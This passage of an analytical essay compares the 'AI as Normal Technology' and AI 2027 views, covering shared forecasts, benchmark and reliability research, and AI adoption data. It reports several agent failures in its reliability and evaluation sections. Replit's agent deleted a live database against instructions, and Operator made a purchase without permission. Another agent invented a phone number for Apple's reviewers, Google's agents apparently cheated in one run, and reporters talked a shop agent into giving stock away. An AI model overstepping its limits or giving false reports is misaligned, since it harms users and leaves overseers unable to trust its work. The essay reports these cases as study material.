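Alexander's last two criticisms were about acting under uncertainty. The essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, unlike nuclear war, because research may yet show that the true risk is zero. Alexander replied that forecasters disagree widely about nuclear war as well. On Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. He also recalled that in early 2020 some people dismissed warnings of a pandemic because they rested on unproven assumptions.

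The essay gives no dates, so he could only guess that its authors thought transformative AI was 50 to 100 years away. He argued that even this would justify preparing now. The guide doesn't directly answer either point. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2035 or 2045, Kapoor and Narayanan said such scenarios make sense only within the other side's view. They prefer policies that would help with many kinds of surprise.

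### Why they reject a middle position

Many readers looked for a compromise between the two texts. In the guide, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that each text describes a coherent worldview with its own account of cause and effect, so combining pieces of both risks contradiction. They add that if they are wrong, they will therefore probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly. They also suggest that their essay may already be the middle ground, since they expect effects on work that most economists would consider large.

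Some mixtures of AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology" are inconsistent. If AI could learn any job by itself and do it better than the best people, it would be odd to expect firms to take decades to adopt it. But someone could consistently believe that AI will soon automate AI research and that courts and hospitals will still change slowly. In June, Kokotajlo asked Narayanan whether he held two separate views, that superintelligence is not coming soon and that it would not transform the economy quickly even if it came, and Narayanan said yes. Either view could be wrong without the other. The guide says that readers can accept its economic arguments without its safety arguments. If AI companies automated their research while other industries adopted AI slowly, the essay could be right about the economy and badly wrong about safety.

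In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting what 2026 would look like. In the guide, Kapoor and Narayanan call its technical predictions "eerily accurate", but say that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded in a discussion with one of them. This supports their claim that knowing what AI can do is little help in predicting its effects on society. It is also a reason to be careful with any prediction about those effects, including the prediction that they will be slow.

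### What both sides agreed in November 2025

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop at CSET, a technology-policy think tank at Georgetown University. They spent two days looking for near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, but found none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides had in common. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen published the final version, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), on 12 November. It lists eleven points of agreement, including some dated forecasts.

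In the first dated forecast, all five thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system, without special tuning for each test, would match or beat human experts on every capability test cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. They thought this possible even for ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether AI can work out unfamiliar tasks. The forecast looks likely to come true on time. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with features that OpenAI had designed.

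The second is about failure. None of the five would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. A human travel agent may choose an inconvenient departure time but won't book London by accident, whereas an AI agent might get lost on the page, book nothing and report success. The difficulty is the long tail of rare errors, because a system that is good on average can still occasionally do much worse than any person. For the same reason, AI may still be unfit in 2029 for settings that need very high assurance. These forecasts have three years to run, but they can hardly be proved wrong because they only describe what would not surprise the five.

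In the third, the five expected that the world in early 2029 would probably look basically as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs and no AI able to discover new science independently. As of October 2026, people still do most jobs, but the part about science is more open to doubt. That month OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Whether this contradicts the forecast depends on what "independently" means, whether mathematics is a science, and how many of the results hold up when checked.

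They also agreed that "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would probably not arrive before 2029. Such a system could learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Nobody has demonstrated one, and ARC Prize did not claim that Astra qualified. The *AI 2027* authors only narrowly agreed. Their median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland, two to four years later than their estimates when they published the scenario.

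Kapoor and Narayanan could accept rapid progress on tests because they think most benchmarks have poor *construct validity*, meaning that they don't measure what people take them to measure. A system that beats every human on a programming test may still be unable to replace a software engineer. *AI 2027* accepts that there is a gap between test results and real work but considers it smaller, and treats some tests of AI research as important evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years, a figure that the original essay doesn't give.

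### The condition about strong AGI

The article's first two points describe AI before and after strong AGI. Until strong AGI arrives, all five authors say, AI will be a normal technology. It will work mostly as a tool, industries will hand over tasks slowly, and people whose tasks it takes over will probably find others. (The *AI 2027* authors add that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, as it approaches that level.) After strong AGI arrives, people could no longer count on finding new tasks, because it would be at least as good as they are at learning them.

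Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that if anyone develops and deploys strong AGI within ten years, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". This concession matters because their argument sets few deadlines. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates that made strong AGI more likely than not to exist by 2035.

"No longer useful" is a softer verdict than "failed", and the condition still wouldn't be met if a company developed strong AGI without deploying it. But Kapoor and Narayanan also say that nobody can build strong AGI in the laboratory, because they think it would require a slow feedback loop with the real world. If a laboratory did build it within the decade, that would count against their view even if the company never released it.

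If strong AGI came slowly instead, through long use in the real world, the authors think their framework might remain helpful, but they decline to predict what would follow. The agreement therefore commits them only to saying that AI will be a normal technology for as far ahead as they think anyone can plan.

### The policies they share

Kapoor and colleagues also agreed on policy, which Kapoor and Narayanan had called more important than agreeing on beliefs. All five consider alignment unsolved and want more research on it. Until it is solved, they say, people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and never give one enough power to cause a catastrophe. They agree that today's systems should not have autonomous control over nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.

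They want laws that require the leading developers to disclose their safety measures. They also want independent audits during and after training, better protection for whistleblowers, and enough experts in government to follow what the industry is doing. All five think the spread of AI products through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn from using them.

The two sides disagree again about systems much more capable than people. The *AI 2027* team expect other forms of control to fail with such systems, so they consider alignment essential, and they can imagine handing over important decisions to systems that have passed rigorous tests. Kapoor and Narayanan think alignment helps but put more weight on other ways of managing AI after its release. A government could still adopt every policy in the article without deciding who is right about the 2030s.

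### How fast has AI 2027 come true?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared AI 2027's predictions for 2025 with what happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on quantitative measures ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. The graders' preferred averaging methods, which group predictions by category, gave 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

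In *AI 2027*, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence begins about 21 months after publication and ends about 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would begin after about 32 months and end after about 51, so *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. Its authors expected a somewhat later date in practice, because they thought computing power and the number of researchers would grow more slowly.

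Some of the shortfall came from a mistake about the starting point. AI Futures Project explains that, when it wrote the scenario, it overestimated how much AI was already speeding up programmers, because a study that found the tools slowed them down had not yet come out. After the correction, coding speed-up scored very low. AI companies' revenue, however, was running ahead of the scenario, as a team member pointed out in a reply on the blog Second Thoughts.

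The forecasters graded their own predictions, but they gave themselves a mediocre mark and published the less flattering average. Still, the grade does little to support Kapoor and Narayanan's view. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario would come true a year or two late, while Kapoor and Narayanan think it won't come true for decades, if at all. They also never denied that revenue or test scores might grow quickly. The grading covers the period before research is automated, and the two sides disagree about what happens afterward.

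### Which observations can separate the two views?

Much of the news cited in support of either "AI as Normal Technology" or *AI 2027* is consistent with both, including higher test scores and an AI agent that botches a flight booking. An economy that still looks ordinary in early 2029 would also fit both, because in Kokotajlo's scenario the economy changes little until superintelligence exists. Even evidence that most industries are adopting AI slowly can't refute *AI 2027*, which predicts slow adoption until shortly before strong AGI.

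A better test will come when AI takes over a large part of AI research. If another bottleneck then limits the pace, as happened with earlier partial automation, that would support Kapoor and Narayanan. It would cast doubt on their claim about real-world feedback if overall progress accelerates dramatically and the resulting systems master work they never practised outside the laboratory.

The two sides also disagree about how long AI will remain unreliable at real jobs once it passes nearly all of today's tests. *AI 2027* expects the unreliability to disappear within about ten years, and plausibly within five. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to take much longer. Persistent unreliability in the mid-2030s would be hard to reconcile with the *AI 2027* forecast.

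The fourth step in the chain has to be tested separately. Even if superintelligence existed, factories, hospitals and ministries might still take decades to change. Kapoor and Narayanan would then have been wrong about what AI can become but right about how slowly economies would adopt it. Evidence from today's weaker systems can't settle whether that would happen.

Outsiders may not see the first of these signs, because it would appear inside a few companies that are free to keep it secret. The joint article's last point is that information about the latest capabilities should reach the public quickly, which matters for the argument as well as for safety. All five authors say that a rapid improvement in AI capabilities could be catastrophic if it happened in secret. They also said they were working together on measurements that could distinguish the two futures. Kapoor and Narayanan planned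 to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard from a set of tests into an early-warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They wrote that when AI crosses such thresholds, their claims about slow diffusion will be tested much more severely.

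## How did they answer reasoning models and rising test scores?

Test scores kept rising fast, as Kapoor and Narayanan had accepted they might. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), that length was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. In May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar tasks mentioned in the joint article, the best model scored 0.5% when the test appeared in March 2026. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up.

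METR's figures are very uncertain. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its graph cannot show how much better the models of late 2026 are. And if a model completes 16-hour tasks only half the time, an employer who gave it two days' work at a time would have to check all of it.

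### Was o3 already AGI?

In April 2025 OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model trained to search the web and use other tools while working through a problem. Earlier models had access to such tools, but their developers had not trained them to use the tools well. Someone who asked o3 for shopping help could watch it look at a few products, learn from the reviews which features mattered, and search again. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, called it a "jagged AGI", meaning its abilities were very uneven.

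Kapoor and Narayanan replied in May with *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil. They wrote that it "isn't crazy" to call o3 AGI, and that people could learn more from this about the term than about the model. They imagined a later system built the same way but far more competent, which always found the right web page and could download any code it needed. It would play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program, and it would plausibly meet some definitions of AGI. But it could not learn from experience unless its developers retrained it, so if one user guided it through an unfamiliar software library, the next user would have to do so again. They expected such a system to fail badly at many real-world tasks.

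Kapoor and Narayanan also objected to comparing AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project's success was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They think AGI would have neither property. They see no level of capability with special significance, so nobody could observe the moment of success, and any economic effects would still have to wait for slow diffusion. They regard the many competing definitions of AGI as a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that people care about AGI because of its effects, but a system's properties do not determine those effects. Some definitions concern a system's inner workings, such as whether it really understands cause and effect, which researchers have no good way to observe. Many others rely on test scores, which developers can raise without making anything useful. OpenAI's 2018 definition required AI to outperform humans at most economically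 valuable work. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer that standard because it concerns effects, but no laboratory could apply it. Whether AI outperforms a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, and the two think people shouldn't and won't. On this view, people can tell whether a system was AGI only after it has spread.

The essay is convincing about announcements, since a company that declares it has built AGI gives a hospital or a bank no new reason to trust the product and may have commercial reasons for the declaration. The claim that no threshold matters is weaker, because a system may spread quickly through a job once it is good enough, even if people can't say when it reached that point. Six months later, in the joint article with the *AI 2027* team, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that strong AGI within ten years would mean their view had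 failed or lost its use. This is compatible with the essay, since strong AGI has to learn as well as the best humans do and the successor to o3 imagined in the essay could not. But the joint article names a level of capability that would matter a great deal.

### Why a weak GPT-5 did not help their case

In September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to adopt their view. Interest in their original essay had surged after the model's release, and they suspected that disappointed readers had decided AI was reaching its limits. But their view was that no level of capability brings sudden effects, so it matters little whether a new model reaches a supposed threshold. Anyone who had adopted their view because progress seemed to have stalled would have had to abandon it when several impressive models came out in 2026.

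Kapoor and Narayanan were interested in a product change in GPT-5, a switch that automatically chose between a quick model and a reasoning model. Hardly anyone had used reasoning models before then, though the first had come out nearly a year earlier, and the switch dramatically increased their use. OpenAI had also begun sending engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on recommendations for pesticide use. They took this as a sign that AI companies were coming to accept that they would have to build products and help people adopt them.

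The reasoning-model example supports their claim that invention and use are separate stages. It also shows how short the delay between them can be, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can switch them to a new model in a day.

### What an accuracy score leaves out

The original essay had named poor reliability as one reason why capable models do not immediately become useful products. In February 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan tried to measure reliability, together with Stephan Rabanser, a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, and three others. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), starts from public failures of AI agents. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding such changes. When a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, it made a $31.43 purchase without his permission.

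Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long distinguished reliability from average performance. Rabanser and colleagues took four dimensions of reliability from these fields and divided them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when someone repeats the task? | Agreement between results; similarity in the kinds of action; similarity in their order; stability of cost and time |
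| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy with technical faults, with altered data formats and with reworded instructions, each as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence help people foresee failure? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks in which it broke no rule; severity of the violations where it did |

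A well-calibrated agent can still be poor at discrimination, which means being more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. For example, an agent that claims 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which tasks it will fail. To measure discrimination, the researchers take every pair of one success and one failure and count how often the agent was more confident about the success. An agent that chose its confidence levels at random would score 50%.

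The researchers calculate safety risk by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 10% of tasks therefore has a risk of 0.025, the same as an agent that does something disastrous in 2.5% of tasks. Few companies would find the two equally acceptable, and Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score so that averaging doesn't obscure rare disasters.

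### Two agents that both score 70%

Suppose two agents each score 70% on a set of 100 tasks. The first always solves the same 70 and fails the other 30. The second has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Running each task once would give about the same score for both, but running each task five times would show the difference.

| After five runs of each task | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
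|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved all five times | 70 | about 17 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 0 | about 83 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 70 | nearly all 100 |

The figure of 17 is about 100 × 0.7⁵. The researchers calculate the consistency score by comparing how much an agent's results on a task vary between runs with the most they could vary at that level of accuracy. If an agent solves a task with probability *p*, the variance of its result is *p*(1 − *p*). For the erratic agent this is 0.21 on every task, the maximum at 70% accuracy, so its consistency is 0. For the steady agent *p* is always 1 or 0, so the variance is 0 and its consistency is 1.

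(The formula printed in the February preprint divided each task's variance by *p*(1 − *p*) for that same task. This gives every task with mixed results the same score, however the results split. Readers pointed out a mistake in the stated calculation, and the later conference version thanks them for it.)

A company could give the steady agent its 70 tasks and keep the other 30 for people, once it knew which were which. With the erratic agent, someone would have to check everything. But if checking is easy, the erratic agent is more useful. A program could test each answer and rerun the agent until one passed, and would soon finish nearly all 100 tasks, while the steady agent would never get beyond 70. Inconsistency therefore matters most in work where nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one, such as legal advice, and much less in software with good automatic tests.

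### How much more reliable have agents become?

The conference version of the paper covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The researchers tested the models on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and may change bookings or pay refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

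They ran every task five times and, where the model allowed it, turned off the settings that add randomness. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task they asked the agent how confident it was and had another AI model look for broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. In *New Paper*, a summary of the February results for their newsletter's readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan report that outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%. On one of the two tests, most models distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones no better than chance.

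The detailed results were more mixed than the overall finding. Agents coped well with broken tools, but several did much worse when someone reworded a request. Calibration improved clearly in recent models, and the newest ones broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained common. Larger models were often less consistent than small ones, perhaps because they have more ways of attempting a task. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but their gain in reliability was smaller than their gain in accuracy. This last result comes closest in the paper to a direct answer to the advances of 2025.

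Kapoor and Narayanan use the finding to help explain why agents that do so well on tests have had only gradual economic effects. The experiments do not test that explanation, because they contain no data on firms and compare AI models only with one another, not with human workers. Human workers might also be inconsistent. For example, a clerk who received the same refund request on five different days might not always make the same decision.

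Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge ways they might be wrong. They chose their metrics before running the experiments so that their expectations could not influence the choice, but they admit that other people might choose differently. Accuracy might also become so high that the pattern of failures stops mattering. They reply that accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% for this to be true of unsupervised high-stakes work, and they don't think agents based on language models are on course to get there.

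Reliability may be improving quickly even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend of early 2026 continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in three years. Rabanser and colleagues expect slower progress, with going from 90% to 99% about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so on. If each of these steps took two years, an agent at 90% would need eight years to reach 99.999%. That is slow for the AI industry but well short of decades. Poor reliability can therefore explain part of the delay that Kapoor and Narayanan predict, but most of it would still have to come from organisations, laws and habits.

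The experiments also covered only two sets of tasks, a small sample of what agents do, and the researchers ran each set with only one scaffold. They had not yet tried Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, the scaffolds that many programmers use. Two months before the February paper, results from their own benchmark had shown how much the choice of scaffold can matter.

### How their own benchmark fell

In September 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan introduced CORE-Bench, a test of whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of papers in computer science, social science and medicine from their code and data. The agent has to install the software, run the code and answer questions about the results. When the team built the test, the best agents scored about 20%.

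In late November 2025 the team reported that the new Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on *CORE-Bench Hard* with CORE-Agent, the standard scaffold it used for comparing models. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the same model in Claude Code and got 78%. He also found that some tasks were ambiguous and that the marking scheme rejected valid answers or tiny rounding differences. The team checked his work over three days, accepted eight answers that the automatic marking had rejected, and removed one task because its data were no longer online. Claude's score rose to 95%, with two tasks failed. The team announced the result on 3 December in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, and the benchmark's leaderboard now has a notice to the same effect.

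| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The scores in the table date from before the grading corrections. They suggest that a model can no longer be judged separately from its scaffold, though the team was unsure why. Anthropic may have trained its newer models to work well with its own scaffold, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weak models and hindered strong ones. According to the leaderboard's page on *Claude Code*, the run with Opus 4.5 cost $87, while the run with the older Opus 4.1 cost $332 and scored much lower.

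Anyone who relied on the November figure would have thought the best model failed more than half of these tasks, when it could do nearly all of them. Both mistakes made AI look weaker than it was, which suits sceptics. The team could not have known about many of the grading errors earlier, because they only show up when an agent is good enough to find correct solutions the test's designers had not expected. But the episode weakens any argument that "AI still fails our benchmark", including arguments based on reliability results from a single scaffold.

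The team responded quickly. When it built CORE-Bench, it had set aside a private collection of other papers to use once an agent passed 80%, and it now opened that collection for testing. It also publicly announced plans to try agents on real papers at a large scale. That would be harder than CORE-Bench, which includes only code that runs in under 45 minutes and asks for a few specific results from each paper. In June 2026, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used CORE-Bench in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* to argue that researchers should not simply retire a solved test and write a harder one. Researchers can still use the solved test to study whether agents took shortcuts, how efficient and reliable the agents are, and whether their skill carries over to different material.

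### From benchmarks to open-world evaluations

In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argued in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that benchmarks can overstate or understate what AI can do. Benchmark tasks need exact instructions and automatic marking, and developers can train a model on any task that has both. High scores may therefore be a poor guide to performance on messier work. On SWE-bench, a popular programming test, many solutions pass the automatic checks even though the people who maintain the software would reject them. An agent may also score low for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested, such as a website asking it to prove that it is human.

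The proposed remedy is the open-world evaluation, in which researchers give an agent one long, realistic task, help it past incidental obstacles, and study the record of what it did. They aim to find out the most an agent can achieve under good conditions, since what is possible but expensive today may soon be common. Kapoor and colleagues do not classify METR's tests as open-world evaluations because, although METR analyses the agents' records, its tasks are predefined and run in a closed environment.

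Several examples already existed. In February 2025 Anthropic had a Claude model play the video game *Pokémon Red*, and it spent nearly 80 hours stuck in one part of the game. A year later Carlini had Claude build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler worked well enough to compile Linux, the core of a widely used operating system. Another Claude-based agent ran a small shop. Even after improvements made it profitable each week, reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving everything away.

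Kapoor and Narayanan ran their own project, CRUX, with 15 other researchers whose expectations about AI differ widely. In the first test, they asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They cared less about the programming than about the rest of the process, which included signing the app, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review.

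The agent succeeded but made two errors, one of which required a person to step in. It forgot where the correct login details were, and it invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app cost only $25. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had made a decision. The researchers told Apple a month before they published, because at $25 an app, someone could flood the store with thousands of them.

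One success with a simple app shows that an agent can get through a bureaucratic process outside the laboratory with little help, which the authors' emphasis on real-world obstacles might have led readers to doubt. It cannot show how often an agent would succeed, and the researchers do not claim that it does. The invented phone number also shows why reliability still matters. The agent gave a false statement to another company while getting its app approved, and an accuracy score would have counted the attempt as a success.

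### Google's $916 operating system

In May 2026 Google claimed that a team of its agents had built an entire operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two colleagues examined the claim on 22 May in *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, a post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. The "single prompt" turned out to be thousands of lines long, and Google did not say how many attempts it took to write. Google reported that the final run needed no human guidance, but did not say what it counted as guidance or how many runs preceded it. The agents had appeared to cheat in one earlier run.

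The post's authors were also unsure how much of the system was new. Students often write simple operating systems as coursework, and many examples are online. Google said its agents might have reproduced such code, but did not report checking whether they had. It did not release the prompt, the code or the records of the run, so outsiders could not check.

The post still credits Google for publishing the cost, which many similar reports leave out. It also accepts the run as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. That is a considerable concession from two people who had doubted agents in 2025. Their complaints were about what Google had disclosed, and Google could have met most of them by releasing its files.

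### Does the bar keep rising?

Critics of AI sceptics often complain that people raise the standard for human skill whenever AI reaches it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* makes this complaint in general terms. Kapoor and Narayanan's answers could look like an example, because they asked for reliability after models passed the tests and turned to longer and messier tasks after agents solved CORE-Bench.

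The dates largely support the view that Narayanan and Kapoor did not change their standards because test scores rose. They published *AI agents that matter*, a paper about the gap between what agent benchmarks measure and what is useful in practice, in July 2024, before the first reasoning models came out. "AI as Normal Technology" already distinguished capability from reliability, and the team planned the second round of CORE-Bench when it built the first. Narayanan told Princeton University that many teams began open-world evaluations at roughly the same time, including teams at AI companies that had good reason to be satisfied with high benchmark scores. Open-world evaluations are also easier to pass in one respect, since people may help the agent and a single success counts.

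So the reply that usefulness was always the thing to measure is historically fair, but it is less satisfactory as a standard because there is no agreed threshold for usefulness. The authors have set one only for unsupervised high-stakes work, where they ask for at least 99.9% accuracy, and have not said how reliable AI must be for ordinary office work. In February 2026 they also wrote that they had a hunch that research on the other barriers to AGI would find many more measures on which progress has been slow. They may well be right, but people who look for things that AI does badly will always find some, and a long list doesn't show that any one of them holds back adoption.

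Coding assistants are a useful check on the argument because they became popular while they were still unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues explain this by noting that programmers review the output before it takes effect. The reliability needed therefore depends on how much checking a job allows and how serious a mistake would be. To make the standard testable, the authors would need to pick a few kinds of work, say in advance how reliable an agent must be before firms could stop checking it, and then see whether firms stop checking once agents reach that level.

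## Has AI spread slowly so far?

Whether AI has spread slowly depends on the measure. About 45% of employed Americans use generative AI for their jobs, but they use it in only about 6% of the country's working hours. About a quarter of American firms use AI somewhere in the business, but few seem to have reorganised around it. People who call the spread of AI record-breaking are usually counting users. Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to hours of use and to reorganisation, which they expect to take decades.

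| Measure | What the survey covered | Latest American figure |
|---|---|---|
| Users | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | 45.2% of employed adults, spring 2026 |
| Hours of use | Share of all work hours with help from generative AI | 6.3%, spring 2026 |
| Use in business processes | Whether the firm used AI in "any of its business functions" in the last two weeks | 24.6% of firms, autumn 2026 |
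| Reorganisation | Whether the firm had fully integrated AI into its core operations | 18% of AI users among small firms in a Goldman Sachs programme, August 2026 |

### How many people use it?

The share of employed Americans aged 18 to 64 who used generative AI for their jobs rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that the share of adults who used it at work or elsewhere rose from 45% to 62% over about the same period.

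People counted as AI users may use it very little. KSL reports a Gallup poll from autumn 2025 in which nearly half of American workers used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year. Only about a quarter used it a few times a week, and 12% used it daily.

The best-known statistic about AI adoption is that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan say the chart that made this figure famous is irrelevant to the speed of diffusion. The chart compares ChatGPT with Facebook and Instagram, which are of little use until friends join, and with Spotify, which was invitation-only at first. Pokémon Go and Threads grew as fast as ChatGPT or faster, and Threads was "something of a dud". Above all, two months is too short for people to change how they work. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200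 million users.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", since people can ignore what a company offers them. For example, before GPT-5, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose a reasoning model on any given day.

### How many hours do they use it for?

Hours of AI use at work are a better measure of AI's potential effect on the economy than the number of users, and they are growing faster. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose by about two fifths, from 28.2% in late 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of work hours with AI assistance rose by more than half, from 4.1% to 6.3%.

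The average of 6.3% includes people who never use AI. If the 39.2% who used it in the past week work ordinary hours, they use it for about 16% of their working time, or nearly six and a half hours in a 40-hour week. Senior executives use it much less. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found an average of 1.5 hours a week.

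The St. Louis Fed article describes AI use at work as widespread but shallow. Its authors showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations and asked which ones they did with AI. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But the share of people doing a task who used AI for it reached 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks, and exceeded 70% for none.

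Some of the gaps between predicted and actual AI use fit Kapoor and Narayanan's account well. A common method of estimating AI use from the content of a job predicts that 61% of medical secretaries use it, but only 16.8% do. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, where privacy rules apply or mistakes have serious consequences. But about 71% of special education teachers use AI, roughly double the prediction. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, so the survey's authors expect use to deepen as more people gain experience.

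### How far into the business does it reach?

The US Census Bureau surveys firms about AI every two weeks. Until autumn 2025 it asked whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The Economic Innovation Group reports that use on that measure rose from 4.6% of firms at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. In November the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the figure jumped to 17.3%.

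Most of that jump came from the new question, so joining the two series into one line would show a surge in adoption that didn't happen. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* explains that the old wording confused software companies, which don't make goods the way a factory does, and left out firms that used AI only in areas such as finance or customer service.

AI use has risen steadily under the Census Bureau's new survey question. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts it at 24.6% of all firms in the two weeks to 4 October 2026, up 7.3 percentage points in under eleven months. The older, narrower measure had risen 3.9 points in a year, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) calculated from data published on 22 October that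 use among firms with at least 250 employees averaged 40.7% over the latest six surveys. A year earlier, the investment firm Apollo had used the old series to argue that adoption was falling among large companies, but sceptics who relied on that dip were wrong within months.

Other surveys give much higher figures. TechInformed reports that at the end of 2025, about 18% of firms had adopted AI according to the Census Bureau, while 78% of the labour force worked at a firm that had adopted it according to the Atlanta Fed. Part of the difference arises because the Census percentage counts a bakery with three employees and a bank with 50,000 as one firm each. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure from 18% to 32%. The rest comes from differing definitions of adoption and from managers who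 don't know what their staff do. The paper found workers using AI at firms that had not formally adopted it, as well as firms that had adopted it but whose workers did not use it in their tasks.

Another measure is whether businesses pay for AI. More than half did in September 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). The Census percentage is a safer guide to American firms in general, because the Bureau designs its sample to represent them. But large firms matter disproportionately to the economy, so the employment-weighted figure is better for judging economic effects.

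### Have firms reorganised around it?

Most firms that use AI use it for only a few activities. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopting firms used it in three or fewer business functions. The U.S. Census Bureau's survey covers 15 functions, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Sales and marketing was the most common use. Two thirds of users relied on AI only to help people with tasks, and only 2% of firms had reduced employment because of it. But firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in it were more likely to have cut jobs, which suggests that the 2% figure could rise as use spreads within firms.

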